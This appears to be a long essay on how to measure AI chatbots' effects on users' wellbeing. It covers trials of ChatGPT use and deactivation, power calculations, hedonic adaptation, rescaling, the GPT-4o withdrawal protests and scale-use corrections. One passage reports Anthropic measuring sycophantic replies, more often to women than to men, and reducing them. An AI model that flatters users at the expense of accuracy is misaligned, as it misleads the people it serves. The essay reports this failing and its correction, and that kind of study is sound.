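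Adjusting for time also causes a problem, because the mode itself changed how long people talked. They spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text. If researchers compare only people who talked for the same length of time, they are no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups. Someone who types for six minutes may be unusually keen, whereas six minutes is typical with the expressive voice.

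In the trial's most alarming result, participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a length of time, and a bad month could have made them both lonelier and more inclined to chat. The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it, because every group used it. Loneliness fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain this.

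Alongside the trial, OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some users. According to the MIT Media Lab, this study related features of people's conversations to how they felt about ChatGPT. A company can learn from such a study how people behave outside an experiment, but people can like a product that doesn't benefit them.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, not company. Some said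 that without it they had asked other people for help.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that how much people used AI had almost nothing to do with their relationships. One possible explanation is that people with busy social and working lives also use AI a lot, which would hide a harmful effect in a survey. The trial is stronger evidence on this point because the people who gave up AI were chosen at random. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have wanted to feel that it was worth it. A fall in loneliness also doesn't show that their lives were better overall, since they may have got less done.

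The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025). Some discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about casual subjects such as hobbies. About three quarters of the people who received advice later reported following it. But two to three weeks after the conversation, the advice group's wellbeing was no higher than the control group's, which a company would not have detected by counting completed tasks or followed advice.

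Effects on mood appear more quickly. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics, while a comparison group wrote about the same topics in a journal. People rated their happiness straight afterwards, and talking to the chatbot improved their mood. This is good evidence that conversation has an immediate effect on mood that writing alone does not, but it is little evidence of how people would feel a month later. A company that relied on such ratings would favour whatever makes people feel good as the chat ends.

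### Scoring the model instead of the user

A company can check whether its model behaves in ways that experts consider good for people, rather than ask users about their lives. Measuring the effects on people themselves is much more demanding, as an older standard shows. In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, issued IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human wellbeing. Developers who follow it work out whom a system may affect, consult them, choose indicators and keep collecting data after launch. The indicators cover twelve areas, including life satisfaction, affect, health and work, much like a national wellbeing framework. The standard is voluntary, and OpenAI does not mention it in its statements of 2025 and 2026.

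ImpactBench, led by the MIT Media Lab, measures how AI models behave in conversations, without a survey. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues collected 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes an observable behaviour in a conversation, classified as good or bad for people. For example, guiding a student towards working out the answer counts as good. The team simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models, six per metric for each model, and had another AI model judge them.

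The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst at supporting learning and skills, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours 16.3% of the time. This fits some of what Claude users said about losing skills, though simulated conversations can't show that anyone actually lost skills.

The team also checked the AI judge against human experts. The majority of experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.667 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. About one verdict in six was doubtful, which matters more when scores are close. Rankings also changed with the weight given to each benchmark.

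ImpactBench has two practical advantages over a survey. A company can run it before launch, and a model can't raise its score by persuading users that they are happier. But it relies on the experts being right about which behaviours help people. A model could follow every rule for good tutoring and still bore students so much that they stopped studying. Bhutan's happiness index has a similar limitation, although Bhutan does interview its citizens.

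Anthropic uses its own behavioural measure of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In the spring, 8% of the sampled conversations with women contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6% of those with men, according to Huxiu. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic attributes partly to its efforts to reduce sycophancy. A company can track and correct a specific fault like this quickly. Users' life satisfaction did not change significantly over the same months, so Anthropic could not tell from the survey whether the correction had improved anyone's life.

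### How many people a trial needs

To find out whether an update raises life satisfaction, a company needs enough people for the effect to stand out from the ordinary differences between them. With two groups of equal size:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from using a 5% significance test, which would wrongly show a difference in one in twenty trials of an update that has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of the given size four times out of five. If the standard deviation is 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, the formula simplifies to about 63 / effect².

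| True effect on life satisfaction | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.46 points (the UK Treasury's figure for unemployment) | 300 |
| 0.3 points | 700 |
| 0.1 points | 6,300 |
| 0.05 points | 25,000 |
| 0.01 points | 630,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 327 people for each mode of conversation. If it had measured life satisfaction with this spread and compared the final averages, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 0.44 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of losing a job. With the 2,302 people in the advice trial split into two equal groups, the same comparison could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.23 points. The advice trial found no lasting benefit, but a trial of that size could easily miss a small one.

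Small effects matter when a product has many users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If each of them gained or lost 0.05 points of life satisfaction for a year, the total change would be 45 million WELLBYs, about eight times what the UK government hoped to gain by closing its regional gap in life satisfaction.

A company can reduce the number of people it needs by surveying them before and after the trial and adjusting for their first answer. If the two answers correlate at 0.6, roughly what Krueger and Schkade found over two weeks, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 16,000 people per group instead of 25,000. OpenAI could recruit 50,000 people, enough for two groups of 25,000, by inviting one user in 18,000, if everyone invited agreed to take part.

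A study that follows the same people without a control group needs fewer participants, but it can only show that something changed. Under the same assumptions, a follow-up of 624 people would reliably detect a change of about 0.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Anthropic used different scales, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that "no significant change" in its users' life satisfaction could be consistent with a change that would matter a great deal across millions of people.

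Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 1,000 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.18 points to pass the 5% test. If the true effect is 0.05, every positive result that passes will be at least three and a half times the true effect. A company that tests 200 useless updates should also expect about five of them to pass as improvements by chance. If it launches those five and adds up their estimated benefits, it will report a substantial gain in wellbeing when there was none.

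### Dropout, self-selection and short horizons

Dropout raises the number of people a company has to recruit. If only 28% answer the final survey, as in Anthropic's study, a trial that needs 25,000 answers per group has to start with almost 90,000. Extra recruits don't help, however, if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose that an update has no effect and average life satisfaction is 7.0 with or without it. Some users dislike the new version and stop answering surveys. They make up 5% of their group, and their average rating is 5. The average among those who remain is:

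(7.0 − 0.05 × 5) / 0.95 = 7.1

The update appears to have raised life satisfaction by 0.1 points, but this is a mistake, and a larger trial would only make the company more confident in it. The best remedy is to keep surveying everyone who was in the trial at the start, including people who have stopped using the product. This may be difficult for companies, because people who have closed their accounts have little reason to answer.

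Self-selection also limits whom the results apply to. People who volunteer to go without AI for two weeks may be those who find it easiest to give up, or those who already suspect it is bad for them. In Anthropic's survey, 69% of respondents thought they could easily go a day without AI. The rest may include the people a company should worry about most, and they are probably the least likely to join a trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues.

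A trial may also end too soon to detect changes in life satisfaction, which can take months to respond to a new job or a neglected friendship. A company may replace its model before the first survey results are in. To measure slow effects, it would have to keep some users on an old version for a long time, or compare groups that received different series of updates.

Even a long trial with no dropouts can miss effects on people outside it. When participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave up AI, some turned to other people for help. Those people may have enjoyed helping or found it a nuisance, and researchers could not learn which by surveying only the participants.

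## If people adapt, what does an unchanged score mean?

Even a years-long trial can leave a company unsure what happened to its users. If their scores return to the old level, they may have adapted, started using the scale differently, or stopped hoping for what they lost.

### Three routes to the same answers

Suppose a violinist injures her hand and has to give up performing. She rates her life satisfaction at 7 before the injury, then at 5, 6 and 7 in the three years after.

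Perhaps she has come to enjoy teaching as much as she once enjoyed performing. If so, her satisfaction really has recovered, which is adaptation.

Alternatively, she may feel as bad as she did in the first year, but have met people in hospital with far worse injuries. Her idea of the worst possible life has changed, so she now rates as a 7 a state she would once have called a 5, a shift known as rescaling.

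She may also judge her life against the life she hopes for, and have given up hoping for work she loves. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" when people adjust what they want to what they think they can get.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Her answer in every case** | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Adaptation: satisfaction she feels | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rescaling: satisfaction she feels | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
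| Rescaling: points her scale has moved down | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowered hopes: the life she has | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowered hopes: the life she hopes for | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

In the last case, her satisfaction is 10 minus the gap between the life she hopes for and the life she has.

If she adapted, the injury lowered her life satisfaction by 2 points for one year and 1 point for another. That is a loss of 3 WELLBYs, or £39,000 at the UK Treasury's standard value. If she rescaled, her satisfaction was 2 points lower in each of the three years, a loss worth £78,000, and she is still losing £26,000 a year. If she lowered her hopes, the Treasury's method gives £39,000 again, because she is as satisfied as before. But she still lacks what she lost, and it would be odd for a government to treat her as compensated because she has stopped minding.

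### Why the claim that people adapt to everything failed

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people judge their circumstances against what they are used to, so the pleasure of any improvement fades. They called this the "hedonic treadmill". *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) points out that the theory implied that any policy to make a population happier would fail.

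The best-known evidence that people adapt came from a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, which compared lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents, and a control group. The study was small and measured everyone only once, so it could not show how anyone's happiness had changed. The paralysed people were significantly less happy than the controls. According to Replication Index's draft textbook chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), an influential 1984 review nevertheless described such people as "no less happy" than others, and nobody ever replicated the 1978 study.

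Researchers could test the claim properly once surveys had followed the same people for many years. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used twenty annual waves of a German survey, with over 130,000 answers from people aged 16 to 60, to compare each person's satisfaction before and after six events. They could not rule out that people adapted completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Widowhood had the largest immediate effect, but most of it disappeared within about two years.

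Men did not fully adapt to unemployment, however. In their first year out of work, they were 0.76 points less satisfied than when they were outside the labour force, for example as students. The loss was 0.78 points in the second year and still 0.52 among men unemployed for five years or more. Women's loss started at 0.53 points and shrank to 0.15, but so few women stayed unemployed for five years or more that the last figure is very uncertain.

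Small numbers also limit what the study shows about the other events. Only 123 men lost their wives, so the study could easily have missed a lasting effect. An analyst who used the year before unemployment as the baseline would underestimate the fall in satisfaction, because men were already 0.27 points less satisfied that year.

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann et al., 2012) pooled 188 publications covering 65,911 people and found that the speed of adaptation varied between the eight events studied, four family events and four work events. According to the summary of these results in Buecker et al. (2023), major events tend to affect how people evaluate their lives for longer than they affect how people feel. A company that tracked only mood could therefore see a full recovery while users' life satisfaction was still low.

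Disability provides some of the strongest evidence of lasting change. Richard Lucas followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled, for an average of seven years afterwards in Germany and five in Britain. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, and they adapted little. Some were old and their health was still getting worse, which would hide adaptation. Economists who analysed one of the same surveys with a different method found partial adaptation. Still, Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter", quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's ups and downs may stick*, has held up well.

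Later work has corrected some details. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) reported that people who lost their jobs did not fully return to their earlier level of satisfaction, even after they found new ones. According to Replication Index, studies with better controls did not find this lasting effect, and most people recover when they go back to work. A newer German study of 40,121 people, described in PsyPost's *Happiness and life events*, found that new relationships, moving in together and marriage raise satisfaction for several years, though the effect shrinks each year.

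The original claim failed because it treated adaptation as a general law, when people adapt quickly to some changes and hardly at all to others. A score that recovers also may not show adaptation in the strict sense of getting used to a change. VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* gives the example of someone who learns to use a wheelchair better after an accident. Their satisfaction may rise simply because their daily life has improved.

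A housing experiment shows how a lasting gain can disappear from a general score. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) studied very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, some of whom a charity had chosen at random to receive prefabricated houses in place of shacks. The families who received houses became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that gain was gone after about 28 months. One plausible explanation is that people rarely think about their housing when they judge their lives as a whole. An official who looked only at the general score would wrongly conclude that the houses no longer benefited the families.

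### When people hope for less

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to want only what seems possible, and then report that they are content. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The widows may have come to accept poor health as normal, or they may have needed to be sicker before calling themselves ill. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct, but in either case a government that relied on the answers would have neglected the widows.

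Satisfaction scores can still be useful despite Sen's argument, because people don't always lower their hopes to match their circumstances. Long-term unemployment reduces satisfaction for years, and people in poor countries report lower satisfaction than people in rich ones. Sen's argument is strongest for people who have never known anything better or have no realistic way to escape their circumstances.

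It is also hard to say when lowered hopes are a problem. In a study that Replication Index describes, people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who acquired one later, even those who had lived with it for decades. The better explanation may be that the first group formed their idea of a good life with the disability in it, rather than that they never learned to hope for enough. There is no obvious reason to think their idea of a good life is mistaken. An outsider who overrules their judgement needs evidence that they lack something they would want if they could have it.

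### Has the meaning of the scale changed?

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that rescaling helps to explain why happiness in rich countries has stayed flat as incomes have grown. Under the treadmill theory, people's hopes rise with their incomes, so they feel no better. Under rescaling, they do feel better but become stricter graders. Prati and Senik model the reporting function as:

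answer = (satisfaction − shift) / stretch

The shift is how far the whole scale has moved up, and the stretch is how much wider it has become. If the best possible life improves so that the scale becomes 10% wider, someone whose satisfaction is 8 on the old scale will answer 7.3. If the whole scale instead moves up by 2 points, the same person will answer 6.

Prati and Senik use people's memories to estimate these changes. Someone who rates their life now and their life five years ago in the same interview presumably uses the same scale for both. Americans placed themselves at an average of 6.58 on the Cantril ladder in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but in 1964 they recalled their position five years earlier as 5.92. The original scores show a rise of 0.23 points, whereas people's own comparison in 1964 shows a rise of 0.89.

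Some of that difference comes from poor memory. Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives, then asked them two weeks later where they had stood at the time of the first survey. The recalled scores were on average 0.12 points lower than the original ones. Two weeks is probably too short for the scale to change much, so this gap can be treated as memory error. Subtracting it leaves a rise of 0.77 points. If the scale only shifted, without stretching or shrinking, the 1964 average would be 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

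Prati and Senik repeated this calculation for successive five-year periods up to 2008. If the scale only shifted, satisfaction roughly doubled. If it only stretched, satisfaction rose to 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times its starting level. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. Prati and Senik do not believe Americans became more than twice as happy, because their method assumes nobody adapted. Taking the original scores at face value assumes nobody rescaled, and Prati and Senik think the truth is probably somewhere in between.

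The result depends heavily on the correction for memory error. On average, Americans rated the present 0.74 points above the recalled past, so the improvement would disappear if they consistently understated the past by that much. An error that large would be six times the two-week estimate, and Prati and Senik still found a rise when they assumed an error of 0.6. But they also cite South African data in which the two-week error was about 0.45, so the error differs between populations.

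They have to assume that people misremember by the same average amount over five years as over two weeks. To test whether the error grows with time, they asked 557 people in the UK to recall their income, and found the same average error after one year as after two. This is only weak support for the assumption, because people can remember a salary as a fact, unlike a level of satisfaction.

The most serious objection comes from Prati and Senik's own earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), which analysed answers from more than 60,000 adults in four countries. It found that, looking back, happy people overestimate how much their lives have improved and unhappy people overestimate how much theirs have got worse. Such memory errors would produce much the same pattern as rescaling.

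Ukrainians' average satisfaction rating was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. After correction for rescaling, it fell by about two points. War surely made their lives worse, so the corrected figure is easier to believe. But if unhappy people remember the past as better than it was, the correction could overstate the fall.

Other tests rely less on memory. When Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over the past five years, 42% said it was higher, 20% said it was lower and 38% saw no change. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) uses no recalled satisfaction. It tests whether the same life event moves people's answers by fewer points than it used to, as it should if the scale has stretched. In about 650,000 German answers from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five life events fell by about 35%.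 Taken at face value, this implies that the average rating in the late 2010s would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

The fall was uneven, however. Unemployment lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points in the first period and 0.3 in the last, while the effects of separation and the death of a partner stayed about the same. If people had stretched the scale, all three effects should have shrunk. Harrison notes that the estimates for bereavement are too imprecise to rule this out, but unemployment may instead have become easier to bear. Rescaling over decades probably happens, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

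### What a flat score could hide

Suppose a company follows users of its AI assistant for two years, and their average life satisfaction stays at 7.0. A translator may have gained an hour every evening, enjoyed it for a few months and then taken it for granted. A student may have lost the ability to write an essay unaided, without noticing because the assistant is always there. Some people may have noticed such losses, as the fall in Claude users' sense of capability might suggest. The assistant may also have had no effect on most people, or have helped some as much as it harmed others.

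More surveys of life satisfaction would not help the company much. It could learn more by asking about specific parts of life, as the housing researchers did, and by checking things that do not depend on the scale. For example, it could ask the student to write an essay without the assistant and the translator to record how she spends her evenings. If the translator still has the extra hour and spends it with her children, the company has some reason to count that hour as a benefit, even though her score has returned to 7. If the student can no longer write unaided, the company should not assume from the student's contentment that no harm has occurred.

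A randomised control group solves part of the rescaling problem. If everyone's idea of the best possible life rises as AI improves, the scale changes for both groups and the comparison is still fair. But a control group cannot correct for rescaling that the product itself causes. Some researchers think people rescale when they deliberately compare themselves with others who are worse off, for example to practise gratitude. A chatbot that encouraged this every evening might make people feel better, or it might only make them grade their lives more generously. A chatbot that kept describing more exciting careers could lower their scores without making their lives worse.

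Adaptation also makes early results misleading. If an update raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points for only a month, each user gains 0.025 WELLBYs. A company that assumed the effect would last a year would report 0.3, twelve times the actual gain.

### What happens when people give a product up

Once most people use a product, a company may struggle to find a control group that has never used it. Researchers can instead ask a random group of users to give it up and compare them with users who keep it over the same period. This can reveal an effect that users have stopped noticing.

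The largest experiments of this kind concern social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users gained about an hour a day, and their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. Before the experiment, the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks. Afterwards, those who had deactivated their accounts used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

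Allcott and a larger team later ran two similar trials before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In each trial, one group left the platform for six weeks and the control group left for only the first week. Leaving Facebook for the full period improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small. A trial with 625 people, such as the one in which Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to give up AI, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, unless it adjusted for participants' earlier answers.

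Zhao and colleagues recruited people who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and at least 15 minutes a day, then blocked AI sites with a browser extension. The participants had already had time to get used to ChatGPT, so the fall in loneliness may reflect an effect they had stopped noticing. However, none of these trials can show how satisfied people would be if they had never started using the product.

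Suppose a programmer rates her life at 7 before she starts using an AI assistant and still rates it at 7 two years later. A researcher then takes the assistant away. The programmer has forgotten some of her old skills, falls behind at work and rates her life at 6. After several months she has relearned them and is back at 7. A two-week trial without the assistant would suggest that it was worth a whole point. That is a fair estimate of what she would lose by giving it up suddenly, but she may have gained nothing compared with never having used it.

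The bias can also go the other way, because two weeks without a product may feel like a holiday. The effect of giving up a product also depends on whether other people keep using it. A student who gives up AI while her classmates keep it may get worse marks, but she wouldn't fall behind them if the whole class gave it up. A trial that removes the product from scattered individuals therefore cannot show what would happen if everyone stopped.

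### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o with it as ChatGPT's default model. Many users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "I cried all morning", and an English speaker who felt they had lost a companion.

The distress was real, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4o had made these people's lives better. Luhmann and Intelisano describe opponent-process theory, which holds that the pleasure of something new fades while people still have it. When they lose it, an opposite reaction sets in, peaks shortly afterwards and then fades too. A smoker who misses cigarettes badly in the first week after quitting may still be better off without them. If the theory applies to chatbots, a survey in the week after GPT-4o disappeared would have measured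 users' distress at its peak.

People also tend to overestimate how long a loss will hurt. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) compared Germans' predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with the satisfaction they reported five years later. Recently widowed people were 0.63 points more satisfied than they had expected. If people can misjudge their recovery from a spouse's death by that much, users' predictions about losing a chatbot may also be unreliable.

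Many protesters objected for reasons other than grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other users had built their work around GPT-4o, found its successor less creative, or thought paying customers should be able to choose their model. These are reasonable complaints about a product change, and a company can act on them without deciding whether the old model improved anyone's life. The sample includes only people who posted, so it shows little about the much larger number of users who said nothing.

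*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief rather than a considered judgement that the new model was less capable. That may be right for some users, but grief does not show whether the relationship was good or bad for them. Some may have had nobody else to talk to, and GPT-4o may have helped them through a difficult year.

OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing the model in stages. It could have surveyed users beforehand, let a random half keep GPT-4o for another six months, and repeated the survey after a week and after six months. If the people who lost GPT-4o were less satisfied than those who kept it after a week but not after six months, most of the harm would have come from the sudden change. If they were still less satisfied after six months, that would be good evidence that GPT-4o had suited them better than GPT-5. To find out whether they were better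 off with GPT-4o than with no chatbot, OpenAI would have needed a third group that didn't use one.

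## Does a seven mean the same from two people, and can sevens be averaged?

If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o in stages, it would have compared average life satisfaction between two groups of users. That comparison assumes that both groups use the scale the same way and that its steps are all the same size.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that uses wellbeing data to compare charities, points out that differences in scale use bias a comparison between groups when one group tends to use the scale differently from the other. If paying subscribers tend to choose higher numbers than free users whatever the question, a company will think its subscribers have better lives even if they don't.

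### Anchoring vignettes

The older way to detect such differences is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person whose life respondents rate on the same scale as their own. Suppose Ines and Tom both read about a man with a steady job, few friends and a bad back. Ines rates his life 4 and Tom rates it 6. Tom apparently gives higher numbers for the same life, so his own 7 may be closer to a 5 on Ines's scale.

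This works only if Ines and Tom imagine the same life, and if they rate the man by the standards they apply to themselves. The economist Angus Deaton and others doubt that people imagine the same life. A vignette leaves most things out, and readers may fill the gaps from their own experience. If Tom is happily married, he may assume that the man is too. His higher rating of the man then partly reflects his own good fortune, and a researcher who adjusts for it will remove some of the real difference between Tom and Ines.

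Deaton also suggested testing whether people whose circumstances match a vignette rate their own lives the same as the life it describes. Another limitation is that researchers developed the method for scales with only a few possible answers. According to the Happier Lives Institute, vignette studies generally find that answers are not perfectly comparable, but that the bias is usually too small to turn a positive effect into a negative one.

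### Calibration questions

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, use a broader category called calibration questions. The true answer to a calibration question is the same for everyone, so differences in people's answers reveal differences in how they use the scale. Good vignettes are one example. Another is a picture of a grey circle with the question "How dark is this circle?", which respondents answer on a slider from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). A happy marriage should not make the circle look darker, although eyesight and screen brightness could affect the answer.

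The team surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, between June and December 2022. Of the 5,970 people who finished, 3,358 passed strict quality checks. They answered 33 questions about their own wellbeing and 18 calibration questions, all on the same slider. Nine calibration questions were visual, covering the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on an invented continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime. Each topic had a low, a middle and a high example, so the team could measure both how high people's answers tended to be and how widely they spread them.

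People who rated the pictures highly also tended to rate their own wellbeing highly. The correlation was only 0.12, but it is hard to explain except by a general habit of choosing high numbers. The correlation for the vignettes was 0.39. Vignettes may be better at capturing how people use the scale when they think about their lives, or people may have projected their own lives into them. The original instructions told respondents to imagine that everything else in their life stayed the same. When the team asked about other people's lives, the correlations hardly changed, which suggests that people use their own lives to fill in what the vignettes leave out, whatever the instructions.

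### The shifter and the stretcher

Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's scale use with two numbers:

report = shifter + stretcher × state

A person's state is the number that respondents would give on average if they were all in that person's position. The shifter describes how high someone tends to answer, and the stretcher describes how much of the scale they use. The average shifter is 0 and the average stretcher is 1.

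In this sample, people's answers spread out around a point close to 60 on the slider, so it is easier to measure the shifter there:

report = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (state − 60)

About 95% of the stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6. The table shows what people at those two limits would answer if both had a shifter of 0.

| State | Answer with a stretcher of 0.4 | Answer with a stretcher of 1.6 |
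|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 28 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 68 | 92 |

Shifters varied too, with a standard deviation of about 8 points on the slider.

The model assumes that one person's answers can be converted into another's with a straight-line formula. This held fairly well when the team plotted different groups' average answers against each other, and when they plotted individuals who had answered many more questions.

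The estimates are too noisy to work backwards from one person's report to their state, though this is possible in principle. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in one person's estimated stretcher was 0.27. If someone answers 80 and has a shifter of 0 and an estimated stretcher of 0.5, their state would be 60 + 20 / 0.5 = 100. But if their true stretcher is 0.77, their state is only 86, and if it is 0.23, the formula gives 147, which is off the scale. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, variances and correlations across many people rather than individual scores.

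They tested the correction on something they could check. Respondents rated how tall they were on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, gave their height in feet and inches. A coefficient of 1 would mean the two matched perfectly. The correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is good evidence that the method removes noise, though height is much simpler to judge than how well your life is going.

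### What the correction changes

How a person uses a rating scale may depend on the topic. In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered calibration questions on 60 topics, 388 questions in all. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics, and the rest was specific to particular ones. Someone may be harsher than average when rating their own life but not when rating grey circles, so calibration questions about circles would not detect that harshness.

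The largest change was in inequality, with the variance of wellbeing across people falling by more than half after the team corrected for both scale use and response error. About four fifths of that fall came from response error, so differences in scale use accounted for only about a tenth of the original variance. The correction for error is uncertain because the team assumed that people make errors of the same size when they rate their wellbeing as when they answer calibration questions. If the correction is right, studies that report effects in standard deviations of wellbeing understate them by a factor of about 1.5, because much of the measured spread is not real variation in wellbeing.

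Comparisons between groups changed less. Benjamin and colleagues related life satisfaction to 29 characteristics, such as income, marriage and unemployment, and the results were nearly the same with and without the correction. For anxiety, the correction changed several results.

The two questions differ because their average answers sit at different points on the scale. Other things equal, married people had shifters about 1.24 points higher than unmarried people and stretchers about 0.06 lower. Life satisfaction averaged near 70. At a state of 70 the two differences partly cancel, so scale use alone makes married people answer 1.24 − 0.06 × 10 = 0.64 points higher. The anxiety question, which asked people to rate "you not feeling anxious", averaged near 55. At a state of 55 the differences add up, and scale use makes married people answer 1.24 + 0.06 × 5 = 1.54 points higher. The cancellation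 at 70 is partly luck, so another population might not show the same pattern.

Characteristics such as marital status explained only 7% of the variation in how far people shift their answers up or down the scale (shifters) and 14% of the variation in how widely they spread them (stretchers). Most differences in scale use are therefore between people who share these characteristics. This helps researchers compare large groups, but it also means a company cannot work out a user's scale use from their age and income.

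Two wellbeing researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, reviewed the paper for The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), and both gave it 95 out of 100. Kaiser thought the most important result was that estimates of what determines life satisfaction hardly changed, which is good news for anyone who uses WELLBYs. But he wanted to see it repeated outside an American online marketplace, and compared directly with the older statistical models for vignettes. He also described a trade-off in writing calibration questions. People are more likely to agree on what a circle looks like than on what a life in a vignette is like, but they are more likely to rate that life the way they rate their own. It is unclear whether any question can have both advantages.

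Prati's main concern was the cost of adding calibration questions to surveys. A large survey might have room for two or three, and nobody yet knows how well the correction works with so few. Prati suspects that cost is a major reason why vignettes have not caught on in 20 years. The authors replied that they would use a revised version to consider how few questions are enough. That version will include data from a large representative American survey.

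### Are the steps the same size?

The correction puts everyone on the average respondent's scale, but the steps on that scale may differ in size. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot. Version A leaves every user at 5, while version B leaves half at 2 and half at 9.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users' answers | all 5 | half 2, half 9 |
| Average answer | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average square root of the answer | 2.24 | 2.21 |

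Version B wins if each step on the scale represents the same amount of satisfaction. If satisfaction is instead proportional to the square root of the answer, version A wins, because the three steps from 2 to 5 then represent more satisfaction than the four steps from 5 to 9.

The company might also prefer version A because it cares more about the users at 2 than about those at 9. This is a moral view about whom to help first, and the company could hold it even if the scale were linear. The square root represents a factual possibility about how people feel, and the scores alone cannot show whether it is true.

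Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that this problem is very general. Many surveys ask whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". To compare two groups, researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and estimate each curve's average and spread from the answers. But happiness has no natural unit, so any relabelling of the happiness values that keeps everyone in the same order fits the answers equally well. If the two bell curves have different spreads, some such relabelling always reverses which group has the higher average.

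The proof takes two steps. Call a group's average μ and its standard deviation σ, and replace every level of happiness x with e^(cx), where c is a positive number. The group's new average is:

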